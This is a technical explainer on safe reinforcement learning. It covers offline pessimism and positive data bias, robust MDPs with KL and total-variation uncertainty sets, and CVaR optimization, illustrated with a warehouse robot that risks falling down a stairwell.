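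Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline RL, and involved three simulated bodies (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) learning to run. Hopper and walker2d can fall, which ends the episode, while halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. In the dataset names below, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "expert" data from a well-trained one, "medium-expert" data from both, and "medium-replay" data from the many policies that occurred during training. Scores are always calculated from the true rewards, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

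| Dataset | Method | Policy that made the data | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium | CQL | 44.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | ATAC | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
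| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | ATAC | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with every kind of wrong reward than with the true rewards. Run length and score are strongly correlated in that dataset, because a hopper that stays up longer also gets further. But on halfcheetah's medium-expert data, the wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by half or more, to well below that of the policies that made the data. A halfcheetah cannot fall, so all its runs have the same length, and a policy can stay within the medium-expert data at almost any speed. On halfcheetah's expert data, the wrong rewards made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

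The hopper and walker2d results are more directly relevant to disasters because a fall is a kind of failure. In the hopper-random dataset, an untrained policy fell after 22 steps on average. Policies trained with ATAC on this dataset stayed up for an average of 959 out of 1,000 steps when the rewards were negated, but only 79 with the true rewards.

Much of this difference arises because, before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every transition in which a hopper or walker fell. A recorded fall puts the fallen state in the data, so "the agent can stay within support by falling". With the falls deleted and the true rewards kept, ATAC stayed up for 567 steps. The experiment therefore shows how pessimism can perform once somebody has identified the disasters and removed them from the data.

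With true rewards, the same deletion cut CQL's score on walker2d-medium from 81.4 to 2.1. That is about as low as its score with zero or random rewards, so the low scores probably come more from the missing falls than from the wrong rewards. The CQL policy trained on zero rewards fell after 105 steps on average, compared with 840 for the policy that collected the data. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training becomes less stable without records that mark the end of a run.

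The true rewards also influenced the results through tuning. For every method except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings on each dataset and type of reward, tested the policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. Someone who has only wrong rewards could not do this, and trying out settings on a real robot means accepting some falls. Results could vary even after tuning. For example, PSPI, trained on hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, stayed up for 925 steps during tuning and 546 in the final test.

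Positive data bias can also occur in tasks where the robot cannot fall. On 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards generally succeeded about as often as a policy that copied the data, or more often. In a peg-insertion task, copying succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with true rewards 82%, and ATAC with negated rewards 92%. Li and colleagues helped create the bias by marking each success as a final state, which the learner treats as lasting forever. They say that the original Meta-World data, which lack such markers, generally have no positive bias.

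Later studies have found similar effects in medicine and driving. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains an insulin-dosing policy on patients' preferences and reverses labels to imitate extreme mistakes. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper attributes this to pessimism, but also suggests that the demonstrator was already aiming for good glucose control, which would be a form of positive data bias.

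In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), the effect depends on the algorithm. Reward labels of zero barely affected BPPO but affected IQL and CQL significantly more, because those two build each value estimate on later ones and the errors compound. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) assumes that offline methods largely ignore rewards on purely expert data, and uses a policy trained on zero rewards as a control. None of the three papers tests how often a policy causes a rare disaster. Li and colleagues also did not train MOReL or MOPO, so their paper proves the survival instinct for these two methods but does not test it in experiments.

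### Deleting the costly steps first

Li and colleagues tested the safety guarantee more directly on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car has to press buttons, run in circles, reach goals or push objects. The datasets assign a cost to unsafe steps. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a cost above zero and ran ATAC and PSPI, unchanged, on the rest. They counted a policy as safe if its average total cost per run was at most 34.29, and they scaled the reported costs so that this limit equals 1.

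| Tasks | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push (4) | 0.51 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 1.07 |
| Goal (4) | 0.94 to 2.30 | 0.78 to 2.55 | 0.78 to 1.31 |
| Button (4) | 0.82 to 1.25 | 1.04 to 1.29 | 1.35 to 1.60 |
| Circle (4) | 2.79 to 5.96 | 2.39 to 5.99 | 0.69 to 2.53 |
| Tasks within the limit | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The last column shows the best safe-RL method for each task, chosen from a set of methods that had the full data and the cost limit. Compared with these methods, ATAC did well with a very simple filter. But on the circle tasks, both methods exceeded the limit by a factor of about 2.4 to 6, and the safe-RL methods did much better. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour is hard to learn from the circle data, since other methods struggle there too. Another possible reason is that the filter left no safe policy that could stay within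 the remaining data, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

Even the successes are weaker than expected from the theorem. No transition in the filtered data had a cost, so a policy that stayed within that data would have had a cost of about zero. The lowest cost for either method was 0.51, which corresponds to a total of about 17 per run. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by testing them in the simulator, with three random seeds for each, and call the results preliminary.

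### Where the protection ends

The guarantee holds only if somebody can tell which states are unsafe. If the warehouse log includes 100 falls that nobody labelled, the bottom of the stairwell is part of the data, and a policy that ends there has stayed within the data. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses bad examples instead of deleting them, and the learner infers what to avoid from runs that people have marked as undesirable. Li and colleagues had hoped that learners could do without such examples where collecting them would be unethical, as in medicine. Neither deleting bad examples nor learning from marked ones guards against a danger that nobody has noticed.

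The first condition may fail even when the log contains no disasters, because the condition applies to the distribution that produced the log. If a familiar manoeuvre ends in a crash too rarely to show up in the log, the distribution still includes the crash. Filtering crashes out of the log does not help, because none were recorded, and pessimism about unfamiliar actions gives no reason to avoid a familiar manoeuvre.

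Delayed harm weakens the guarantee in another way. The quantity that Li and colleagues bound is

(1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy has left the data by step t),

which equals the average of γᵀ, where T is the first step outside. Late departures therefore barely count, just as late catastrophes barely lower a discounted return. ATAC used γ = 0.99 on the D4RL runs, which last up to 1,000 steps. Harm that appears after the records stop is harder still. If the short route slowly wears out the robot's brakes, every logged trip may end safely at the bench, and a learner that stays within these trips will wear out the brakes too.

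Records that stop early can help or mislead a learner, depending on what it assumes about the missing part. In the lava example, the learner correctly treats an early end as the worst possible outcome, whereas in Meta-World an end marks success. Someone has to record why each run ended, because if a warehouse's software closes the file when a robot falls and marks the run as finished, the learner may treat the fall as a permanent state that the data covers.

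Diverse data also weaken the protection, because they give the learner more ways to act without leaving the data. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with true rewards to 48.1 with negated ones, though the hopper still stayed up for 910 of 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can do more harm than good when good rewards are unavailable. This contradicts the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible, but Jiang and Xie's description of pessimism as staying within the current data distribution helps explain it. A learner trained on a narrow log of careful driving has few dangerous options, but adding races along the stairwell to the log makes racing familiar.

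Li and colleagues warn that offline RL may behave badly even with the right rewards if the bias in the data is negative, meaning that it runs against what the user wants. They also expect learners to pick up social biases from their data, and think these biases will be hard to correct by changing the rewards. The same would apply to a dangerous habit in data from warehouse drivers.

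## Worst-case return in robust MDPs

An offline learner can easily miss a danger that is not in its log. Robust MDPs offer another way to account for such dangers. The designer specifies which environments are possible, and an algorithm finds the policy whose expected return is highest in the worst of them. If a fall is possible in one of these environments, it counts against the policy even if no log has recorded one. The protection this gives depends on which environments the designer includes and how much the risk of a fall lowers the expected return.

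### The worst environment, not the worst trip

In the standard robust MDP, the designer knows the rewards but not the exact transition probabilities P. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every P that the designer considers possible, and the objective is max over policies π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[G], where G is the return. This is the first of the two objectives that Badings and colleagues compare.

Worst-case return is the expected return a policy would get if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the P that minimizes that return. The adversary can make falls more likely, but the outcome of each trip is still random, and the objective averages over the trips. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) call a decision maker who maximizes this worst-case return "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", where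 ambiguity is epistemic uncertainty and risk is aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose engineers know only that between 0 and 0.5% of the warehouse robot's trips along the stairwell end in a fall. In the worst environment, the edge route returns 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 100, or about 8.5 points, compared with 8 for the long route. The robust policy therefore takes the edge, although in that environment 1,000 trips have a 99.3% chance of including at least one fall. It would switch to the long route only if the uncertainty set included fall rates above one in 109, which is also the break-even rate for ordinary expected return. Robustness replaces the estimated fall rate with the highest plausible one but doesn't change the trade-off between speed and falls. Changing that trade-off requires another objective, such as CVaR, which averages return over the worst runs and is mathematically a worst case over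 reweighted outcomes.

The guarantee resembles the one for the lower confidence bound. If the uncertainty set has a 95% chance of containing the true environment, then there is at least a 95% chance that the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than the calculated worst case. Grand-Clément (2026) sets this result as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

A robust policy may involve experimenting. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the agent does best by tossing a coin every time. With memory, it can toss once, see where it ends up and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 4.3 with memory and 2.4 without. Experimenting works here only because the agent can leave the bad state, unlike a robot at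 the bottom of the stairwell.

### Rectangularity and robust value iteration

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, finding the worst environment is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément shows this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. Any method that could always find the worst environment quickly could also be used to solve this problem quickly.

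The difficulty comes from links between states. Suppose the robot has either soft tyres, which slip on the warehouse ramp, or hard tyres, which slip beside the stairwell. Nobody knows which, but it has the same tyres in both places. An algorithm that works out the worst case one state at a time would not account for this link.

Rectangularity is the assumption that no such links exist. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary picks the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, from a local set 𝒫(s,a), and any combination of picks is allowed. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed that a variant of value iteration then finds the best policy. It starts from any guess at the values, such as zero everywhere, and repeats the update

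V(s) ← max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′)·[ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the inner step finds the local probabilities that give the lowest expected total of reward and future value. The outer step then picks the action for which this lowest total is highest. According to Grand-Clément, each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce it to 1% of its starting size.

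A trip with two moves shows the steps. At the shelf, the robot either takes the long route for 8 points or heads for the edge. At the edge, it drives either fast, for 9 points with a fall probability between 0 and 2%, or slowly, for 8.5 points with a fall probability between 0 and 0.2%. The robot again loses 100 points if it falls, and γ is 1 because the trip is short. All values start at zero.

In the first round, driving fast has a worst-case value of 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.82, and driving slowly has one of 0.998 × 8.5 − 0.002 × 100 = 8.28, so the edge gets a value of 8.28. At the shelf, the long route is the better choice in this round, with 8 points, because the edge's value was still zero when the round began. In the second round, heading for the edge is better because it is now worth 8.28. The third round changes nothing. The robust policy is to go by the edge and drive slowly, with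 a worst-case rate of two falls per 1,000 trips.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the method to s-rectangular sets, in which the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets that give the adversary a limited budget of changes to divide among the actions in each state. They explain that this makes the result less conservative and typically improves performance. With s-rectangular sets, however, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, it takes the first of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, point out that choosing medical treatments at random raises liability problems, and that pedestrians would find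 a randomizing car hard to predict.

The assumption is hard to avoid entirely. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that these two kinds of rectangular set are the only ones for which state-by-state updates work with every reward function. If the real uncertainties are linked, an engineer can replace the set with a larger rectangular one that contains it, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) does. The true environment then stays inside the set, so the calculated worst-case return may be too low but not too high. For the warehouse, the larger set would include a robot with soft tyres on the ramp and hard ones by the stairwell.

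### Which disasters the set contains

Designers usually build the uncertainty set around an estimate p̂ of the transition probabilities and include all transition probabilities within some distance of it. The choice of distance measure determines whether the worst case can include a disaster that has never occurred.

One common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The set, known as a KL ball, contains every distribution q for which

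Σ q(s′)·log( q(s′)/p̂(s′) ) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the radius. If p̂ gives some next state a probability of zero and q does not, the sum is infinite, so q is outside the set for every finite radius. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) writes this condition into its definition of the set. The formula that algorithms use for the inner step shows the same thing. As *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) derives it, the lowest expected value over a KL ball is the maximum over α > 0 of

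−α·log( Σ p̂(s′)·e^(−V(s′)/α) ) − αρ.

This formula multiplies each next state's value by the state's estimated probability. A state with an estimated probability of zero therefore has no effect on the result, however low its value is.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A ball of radius 0.05 lets the adversary move 5 percentage points of probability to any state in the model, including one that the estimate rules out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of worst-case methods, calls giving weight to a ruled-out scenario "popping". KL divergence doesn't allow popping, though it does let the adversary remove all of a scenario's weight.

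Reversing the roles of q and p̂ in the KL formula allows weight on unseen states, unless the designer forbids it. Ho and colleagues treat both versions and call the reversed one the Burg entropy. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restricts reversed balls to the next states that the estimate already allows. The table gives the highest probability of a disaster that each set contains without such a restriction.

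| Estimated probability of disaster | KL ball, radius 0.05 | Reversed KL ball, radius 0.05 | Total-variation ball, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% |

A KL ball can greatly increase a small estimated probability, but it leaves an estimate of zero at zero. Suppose the true fall rate on the edge route is one in 1,000 trips, and the log holds 1,000 of these trips. If the log includes one fall, the KL ball allows a fall rate of 2.3%, the edge route's worst-case return drops to about 6.5 points, and the robot takes the long route. But there is a 37% chance that the log includes no falls, in which case the edge route's worst-case return is 9 points and the robot takes it. When the estimate comes directly from the log, a KL ball therefore protects only against disasters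 that the log already includes.

### When every action may lead to disaster

A total-variation ball allows for a fall that nobody has seen, but it does so on every route, including the long route, which goes nowhere near the stairwell. With a radius of 0.05 for both routes and no recorded falls, the worst-case return is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 for the edge route and 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6 for the long route, so the robot takes the edge route.

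The designer can correct this by using knowledge of the building to rule out falls on the long route. The designer can also use a smaller radius where there are more records. With a radius of 0.005, the long route's worst-case return is about 7.5, and the robot takes that route. A radius set this way works like the penalty in a lower confidence bound and has the same bias towards actions with many records.

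The problem gets worse over many steps. If the adversary can cause a disaster with 5% probability at every step, even a policy that is perfectly safe in the estimated model has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving 100 steps. In a task that pays 100 points for surviving 100 steps and nothing otherwise, suppose a careful policy has no estimated risk, while a hasty policy collects one extra point at the start but has an estimated 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster at each step.

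| Environment | Return of the careful policy | Return of the hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | 100 | 91.5 |
| Worst case, KL ball of radius 0.05 at every step | 100 | 10.9 |
| Worst case, total-variation ball of radius 0.05 at every step | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Worst case, the same total-variation ball at one step only | 95 | 87 |

With total variation at every step, the hasty policy has the better worst case. Disaster is so likely under both policies that the extra point matters more than the difference in risk. Extreme pessimism about the environment therefore leads to the more dangerous choice. With a long-run average reward instead of a fixed number of steps, the objective would not distinguish the policies, because both would eventually enter the failure state and stay there.

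Experiments sometimes use much larger radii. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares robust and ordinary policies with a total-variation radius of 0.6. The robust policies achieve a higher worst-case reward, as intended. But in a task with a permanent failure state that the adversary could always reach, an agent's worst-case chance of surviving ten steps at this radius would be about one in 10,000.

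Wu and colleagues criticize rectangular sets for allowing the worst case to occur in every state at once, which they say rarely happens in practice. They study a remedy by Mannor, Mebel and Xu called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", in which the adversary may change the probabilities for at most k state-action pairs and the rest keep their estimated values. The last row of the table shows the case k = 1, with a different state at each step, and the careful policy again does clearly better.

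Under such a budget, however, evaluating even one policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Wu and colleagues prove that even with k = 2, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero. Mannor and colleagues found an efficient method for a version in which both the agent and the adversary can react to what has happened so far. But someone still has to choose k, and a single cause such as a wet floor can raise the risk in many places on the same day.

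### Choosing among policies with equal worst cases

Robust value iteration does not distinguish between policies that tie in the worst case, even if one of them is better in every other environment. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two states, only the second of which gives a reward. From the first state, one action leads to the second state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action reaches the second state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. For every other ξ, the action with probability 2ξ is better. At ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, always choosing it gives a return of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for always choosing the other.

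Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if its expected return is at least as high in every environment in the set and higher in at least one. They call a policy best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. To find one, their algorithm first runs robust value iteration. If several policies tie, it keeps those with the highest return in the most favourable environment. If some still tie, it compares how quickly their returns change as the probabilities move away from the two extremes.

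The tie-break was tested on a slippery grid where the agent has two actions for moving in each direction. One slips with a fixed probability p, and the other with an unknown probability of at most p. Both have the same worst case, but the second is better because it may slip less often. PRISM, a program for analysing MDPs, picked the second action in between 21% and 90% of states, depending largely on which action was listed first in the model. With the tie-break, the figure was 100% in every test, and the running time less than doubled.

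The rule could help when the uncertainty set is so broad that every policy leads to disaster in the worst case, because it would then compare policies in milder environments, where some avoid disaster. But it applies only to exact ties. In the 100-step example, the hasty policy's worst case is better by about one point, so the careful policy would be ruled out before the tie-break. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. Their experiments measure running times and the share of best-effort actions, and *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* reports rewards. Neither paper reports how often a policy ends in a failure state, which would test safety more directly.

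### Failure states that nobody has observed

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assume approximately correct transition probabilities for the whole environment. To learn these probabilities, an agent would have to explore and observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

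The objection applies very well to a KL ball around logged frequencies. It is less convincing for sets that are wide where data are scarce, because a wide enough set includes transitions that nobody has observed. Even then, the algorithm needs a value for the state that such a transition leads to, and the agent can't learn that value without visiting the state.

The same difficulty arises in robust learning by trial and error. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls it "support shift". Under a total-variation set, the worst-case environment may lead to states that never occur in the training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) notes that the amount of data needed can then grow exponentially. KL balls avoid the problem only because they leave out the unseen states. *Distributionally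 Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the analysis to several agents and concludes that learners cannot find the best robust policy without further assumptions.

The usual remedy is to assume that the lowest possible value is known and equal to zero. The adversary can then do no worse than send the agent to a state with value zero, and the learner can calculate the effect without having visited that state. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) makes a stricter assumption, that there is a given set of failure states that give no reward and that the agent never leaves. This assumption is meant to make learning possible rather than to prevent accidents, but it suggests a reply to Cohen and Hutter, which is that designers can add failure states to the model themselves. For example, an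 engineer can model the danger of stairs without letting a robot fall, by adding the bottom of the stairwell as a state with a return of −100 and allowing transitions to it from every position near the edge.

This is a good answer for known dangers, provided that the engineer also specifies which actions could lead to each failure. If the model makes the bottom of the stairwell reachable from everywhere, the long route again looks as dangerous as the edge. The answer doesn't work for unknown dangers. Cohen and Hutter assume that nobody can define all the bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment, and that if somebody could, it would be simpler to program the agent to avoid them. Their agent instead takes the worst case over entire models of the world and needs no list of failures.

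## Optimizing the worst runs instead of the average

A robust MDP takes the worst case over environments but still averages over the runs within each one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level λ instead averages the return over only the worst fraction λ of runs, for example the worst 5%. At λ = 1 it equals the ordinary expected return, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible return. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), maximizing CVaR should produce policies less prone to catastrophic outcomes than maximizing the mean does.

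### How much a rare fall counts

On the dry warehouse floor, one edge trip in 1,000 ends in a fall and returns −100, while the others return 9. Falls make up 0.001/0.05, or 2%, of the worst 5% of trips, so CVaR at the 5% level is 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.82. Falls make up 10% of the worst 1%, which gives a CVaR of −1.9. The long route always returns 8, so a robot that maximizes CVaR at either level takes it. By contrast, maximizing a lower confidence bound on the mean led to the edge route here, even with 100,000 recorded trips.

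If a fraction p of edge trips ends in a fall and p is no larger than λ, the CVaR of the edge route is

9 − 109·p/λ.

This equals the mean with the loss from a fall multiplied by 1/λ. At the 5% level, the robot acts as if it were maximizing the mean with that loss 20 times as large. It avoids the edge if more than one trip in 2,180 would end in a fall, whereas a robot maximizing the ordinary mean avoids it only if more than one in 109 would. At just under one fall in 2,180 trips, the more cautious robot still walks along the edge, and it has a 37% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 trips.

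The table shows the value of the edge route, with one fall per 1,000 trips, for three returns that a designer might assign to a fall. The long route has a value of 8 in every column.

| Return of a fall | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8.98 | 8.62 | 7.1 | −10 |
| −100 | 8.89 | 6.82 | −1.9 | −100 |
| −1,000 | 7.99 | −11.2 | −91.9 | −1,000 |

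If the designer scores a fall at only −10, a robot that maximizes the 5% CVaR still drives along the edge. Maximizing CVaR, like maximizing the mean, requires someone to assign a score to the fall.

In the last column, every trip in the tail ends in a fall, so more frequent falls would not change CVaR. At the 5% level, CVaR is −100 both for a route with falls on 5% of trips and for one with falls on half of them. If every available policy has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe per run, maximizing CVaR at this level does not favor the safest one.

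### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR can also be written as a worst-case expectation. For a finite number of outcomes ω with ordinary probabilities p(ω), Grand-Clément gives the formula

CVaR at level λ = min over q of E_q[G], where 0 ≤ q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/λ for every ω.

Here G is the return and q is another probability distribution over the same outcomes. At the 5% level, an adversary may make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. In the warehouse, the adversary raises the share of falls from 0.1% to 2%, which lowers the expected return to 6.82, the same value as before.

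Many other risk measures, called coherent, have the same form but use a different set of allowed distributions. The entropic value at risk at level λ uses a KL ball of radius −log λ, the kind of uncertainty set used in some robust MDPs. At a level of 95%, the radius is about 0.05 and the risk measure is close to the ordinary mean. At 5%, the radius is about 3.

CVaR therefore has the same limitation as a KL ball. It reweights outcomes by multiplying their estimated probabilities, so an outcome with an estimated probability of zero has no effect on CVaR at any level. If the log contains no falls, looking at the worst 1% of edge trips instead of the worst 5% doesn't help.

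### Whole runs or single steps

The calculations so far use static CVaR, which applies to the total return of a run. Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic, applies the risk measure ρ again at every step:

ρ( r₀ + γρ( r₁ + γρ( r₂ + … ) ) ).

Grand-Clément shows that the nested version is equivalent to an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP in which the adversary can multiply the probability of each next state by up to 1/λ. In the static version, the product of these factors along a run cannot exceed 1/λ.

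The difference matters when an accident needs several unlikely events. Suppose the robot falls only if its wheels slip, which has a 1% chance, and its brakes then fail, which also has a 1% chance, so one trip in 10,000 ends in a fall. At the 5% level, static CVaR raises the chance of a fall to 0.2%, and the edge route is worth 8.78. Nested CVaR raises the chance of each event to 20% and so the chance of a fall to 4%. The edge route is then worth 4.64, and the robot takes the long way round, which it doesn't do under static CVaR.

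But nested CVaR also magnifies harmless noise. If a robot gains or loses 0.1 point with equal probability at each of 100 steps, nested CVaR at 5% counts a loss at every step, for a total loss of 10 points, while static CVaR at 5% gives a loss of about 2 points. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) describes nested measures as more conservative and static ones as easier to interpret. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), static CVaR favours actions that do better in general, while the iterated version keeps the agent out of catastrophic states.

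Static CVaR can also make a policy depend on past luck. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses the standard formula

CVaR at level λ = max over b of { b + (1/λ)·E[ min(G − b, 0) ] },

in which b is a threshold and only shortfalls below it count. The agent therefore has to keep track of its running total. If a robot has lost so many points that it will finish below b whatever it does, it maximizes ordinary expected return from then on, and the edge route may become attractive again. After a good start, the agent instead becomes more cautious.

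Nested measures avoid such reversals because they are time consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this property for costs to mean that if two plans cost the same now and one looks no riskier from the next step on, that plan must also look no riskier now. However, a nested score can depend on when chance events occur as well as on the distribution of total returns. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only coherent measures that avoid both problems are the mean and the lowest possible return.

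### Three ways to learn a tail from a log

Most offline methods that optimize CVaR estimate the whole distribution of returns for each state and action through its quantiles, instead of a single Q-value. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the return that 10% of runs fall below. Averaging the quantiles from 0 to λ gives the CVaR.

Offline, these estimates can be badly wrong for unfamiliar actions. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) addresses this by staying close to the behaviour policy. Its method, O-RAAC, trains a neural network to imitate the actions in the log, then makes a limited adjustment to each imitated action to raise the predicted CVaR. On data from a partly trained simulated cheetah, O-RAAC's average return over the worst 10% of runs was 214, compared with −55 without the imitation.

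Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, extend CQL instead. Their method, CODAC, lowers the predicted quantiles of unfamiliar actions. In the idealized version that they analyse, each update is

quantile(τ) ← target quantile(τ) − c(s,a), for every τ between 0 and 1.

The amount c depends on how unfamiliar the action is, as in CQL. It is the same for every quantile, so a single update lowers the mean and the CVaR equally.

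Ma and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, all the learned quantiles are lower bounds on the true ones with high probability. This implies a lower bound on CVaR at every level. But the proof assumes that the return distribution has a density of at least some ζ > 0 everywhere between the lowest and highest possible returns. This assumption fails in the warehouse, where trips return either 9 or −100.

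Even if the one bad trip in 1,000 could have any return in that range, ζ would be at most about 0.00001 per point. The error term in the proof is proportional to 1/ζ. With two states, two actions and a 5% chance of error, this term would exceed the 109-point range until the log held about 58 million records of the action. The term is so large because a tiny error in the probability of a fall can move a quantile from 9 to −100. CVaR changes gradually with that probability, so the difficulty comes from bounding every quantile at once.

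1R2R, the method of Rigter and colleagues, does not need a separate penalty for unfamiliar actions. It trains several models of the environment on the log and pools their predictions. For each simulated step it draws ten candidate next states, shifts probability towards those with low values, and trains the policy on the result. Where data are scarce, the models disagree and the candidates spread out. Where the environment is random, they spread out too. If all predictions are Gaussian and value is linear in the next state, the estimated value drops by an amount proportional to

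√( σ_E² + σ_A² ),

where σ_E measures disagreement among the models and σ_A the randomness within each. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty thus enter through the same risk measure.

This method works better for ordinary variation than for rare disasters. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a 3-metre fall. In a Gaussian with the same mean and spread, the fall lies more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian models do not suit environments with several distinct kinds of outcome, which would include falling and not falling. Even with a perfect model, a set of ten candidates would include the fall only about 1% of the time. The CVaR version used levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the reweighting at most doubles the fall's probability at each step, though the effect can build up over many steps.

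### What the experiments measured

Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested their approach, without the offline part, on a simulated car that risks a 25-point penalty whenever it exceeds a speed limit. The learner that optimized the worst 10% of runs never exceeded the limit, and it averaged 48.0 both overall and in its worst 10% of runs (its CVaR). A learner that optimized the mean averaged 79.8 overall but only 15.6 in its worst 10%, so the first learner gave up average return for better results in the worst runs. However, penalties were common for the second learner. It spent 13 steps above the limit with a 20% chance of a penalty at each, so about 95% of its runs included at least one.

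Ma and colleagues used a task in which a point moves across a square to a goal, with a risky region in the way. Each step in the region has a 10% chance of an extra 50-point penalty. Over 100 test runs, the version of CODAC that optimized CVaR took no steps there, compared with 108 for the version that optimized the mean and 139 for O-RAAC. The extra penalty averages 5 points per risky step, while an ordinary step loses at most about 1.4 points, so going around the region is also better on average. The CVaR version of CODAC had a higher mean return than the mean version, −6.05 against −8.60. A learner could therefore avoid the danger in this task by estimating the mean correctly.

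On a harder version of the task with a four-legged robot, the agent that optimized CVaR still spent about 3.5 steps per run in the risky region, compared with 9.4 for the agent that optimized the mean.

Rigter and colleagues tested a clearer trade-off, in which an agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. If the agent waits, it may get a better rate or a much worse one. They also simulated HIV treatment with drugs whose effectiveness varies. In the table, higher scores are better, and "worst 10%" is static CVaR.

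| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| The same without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
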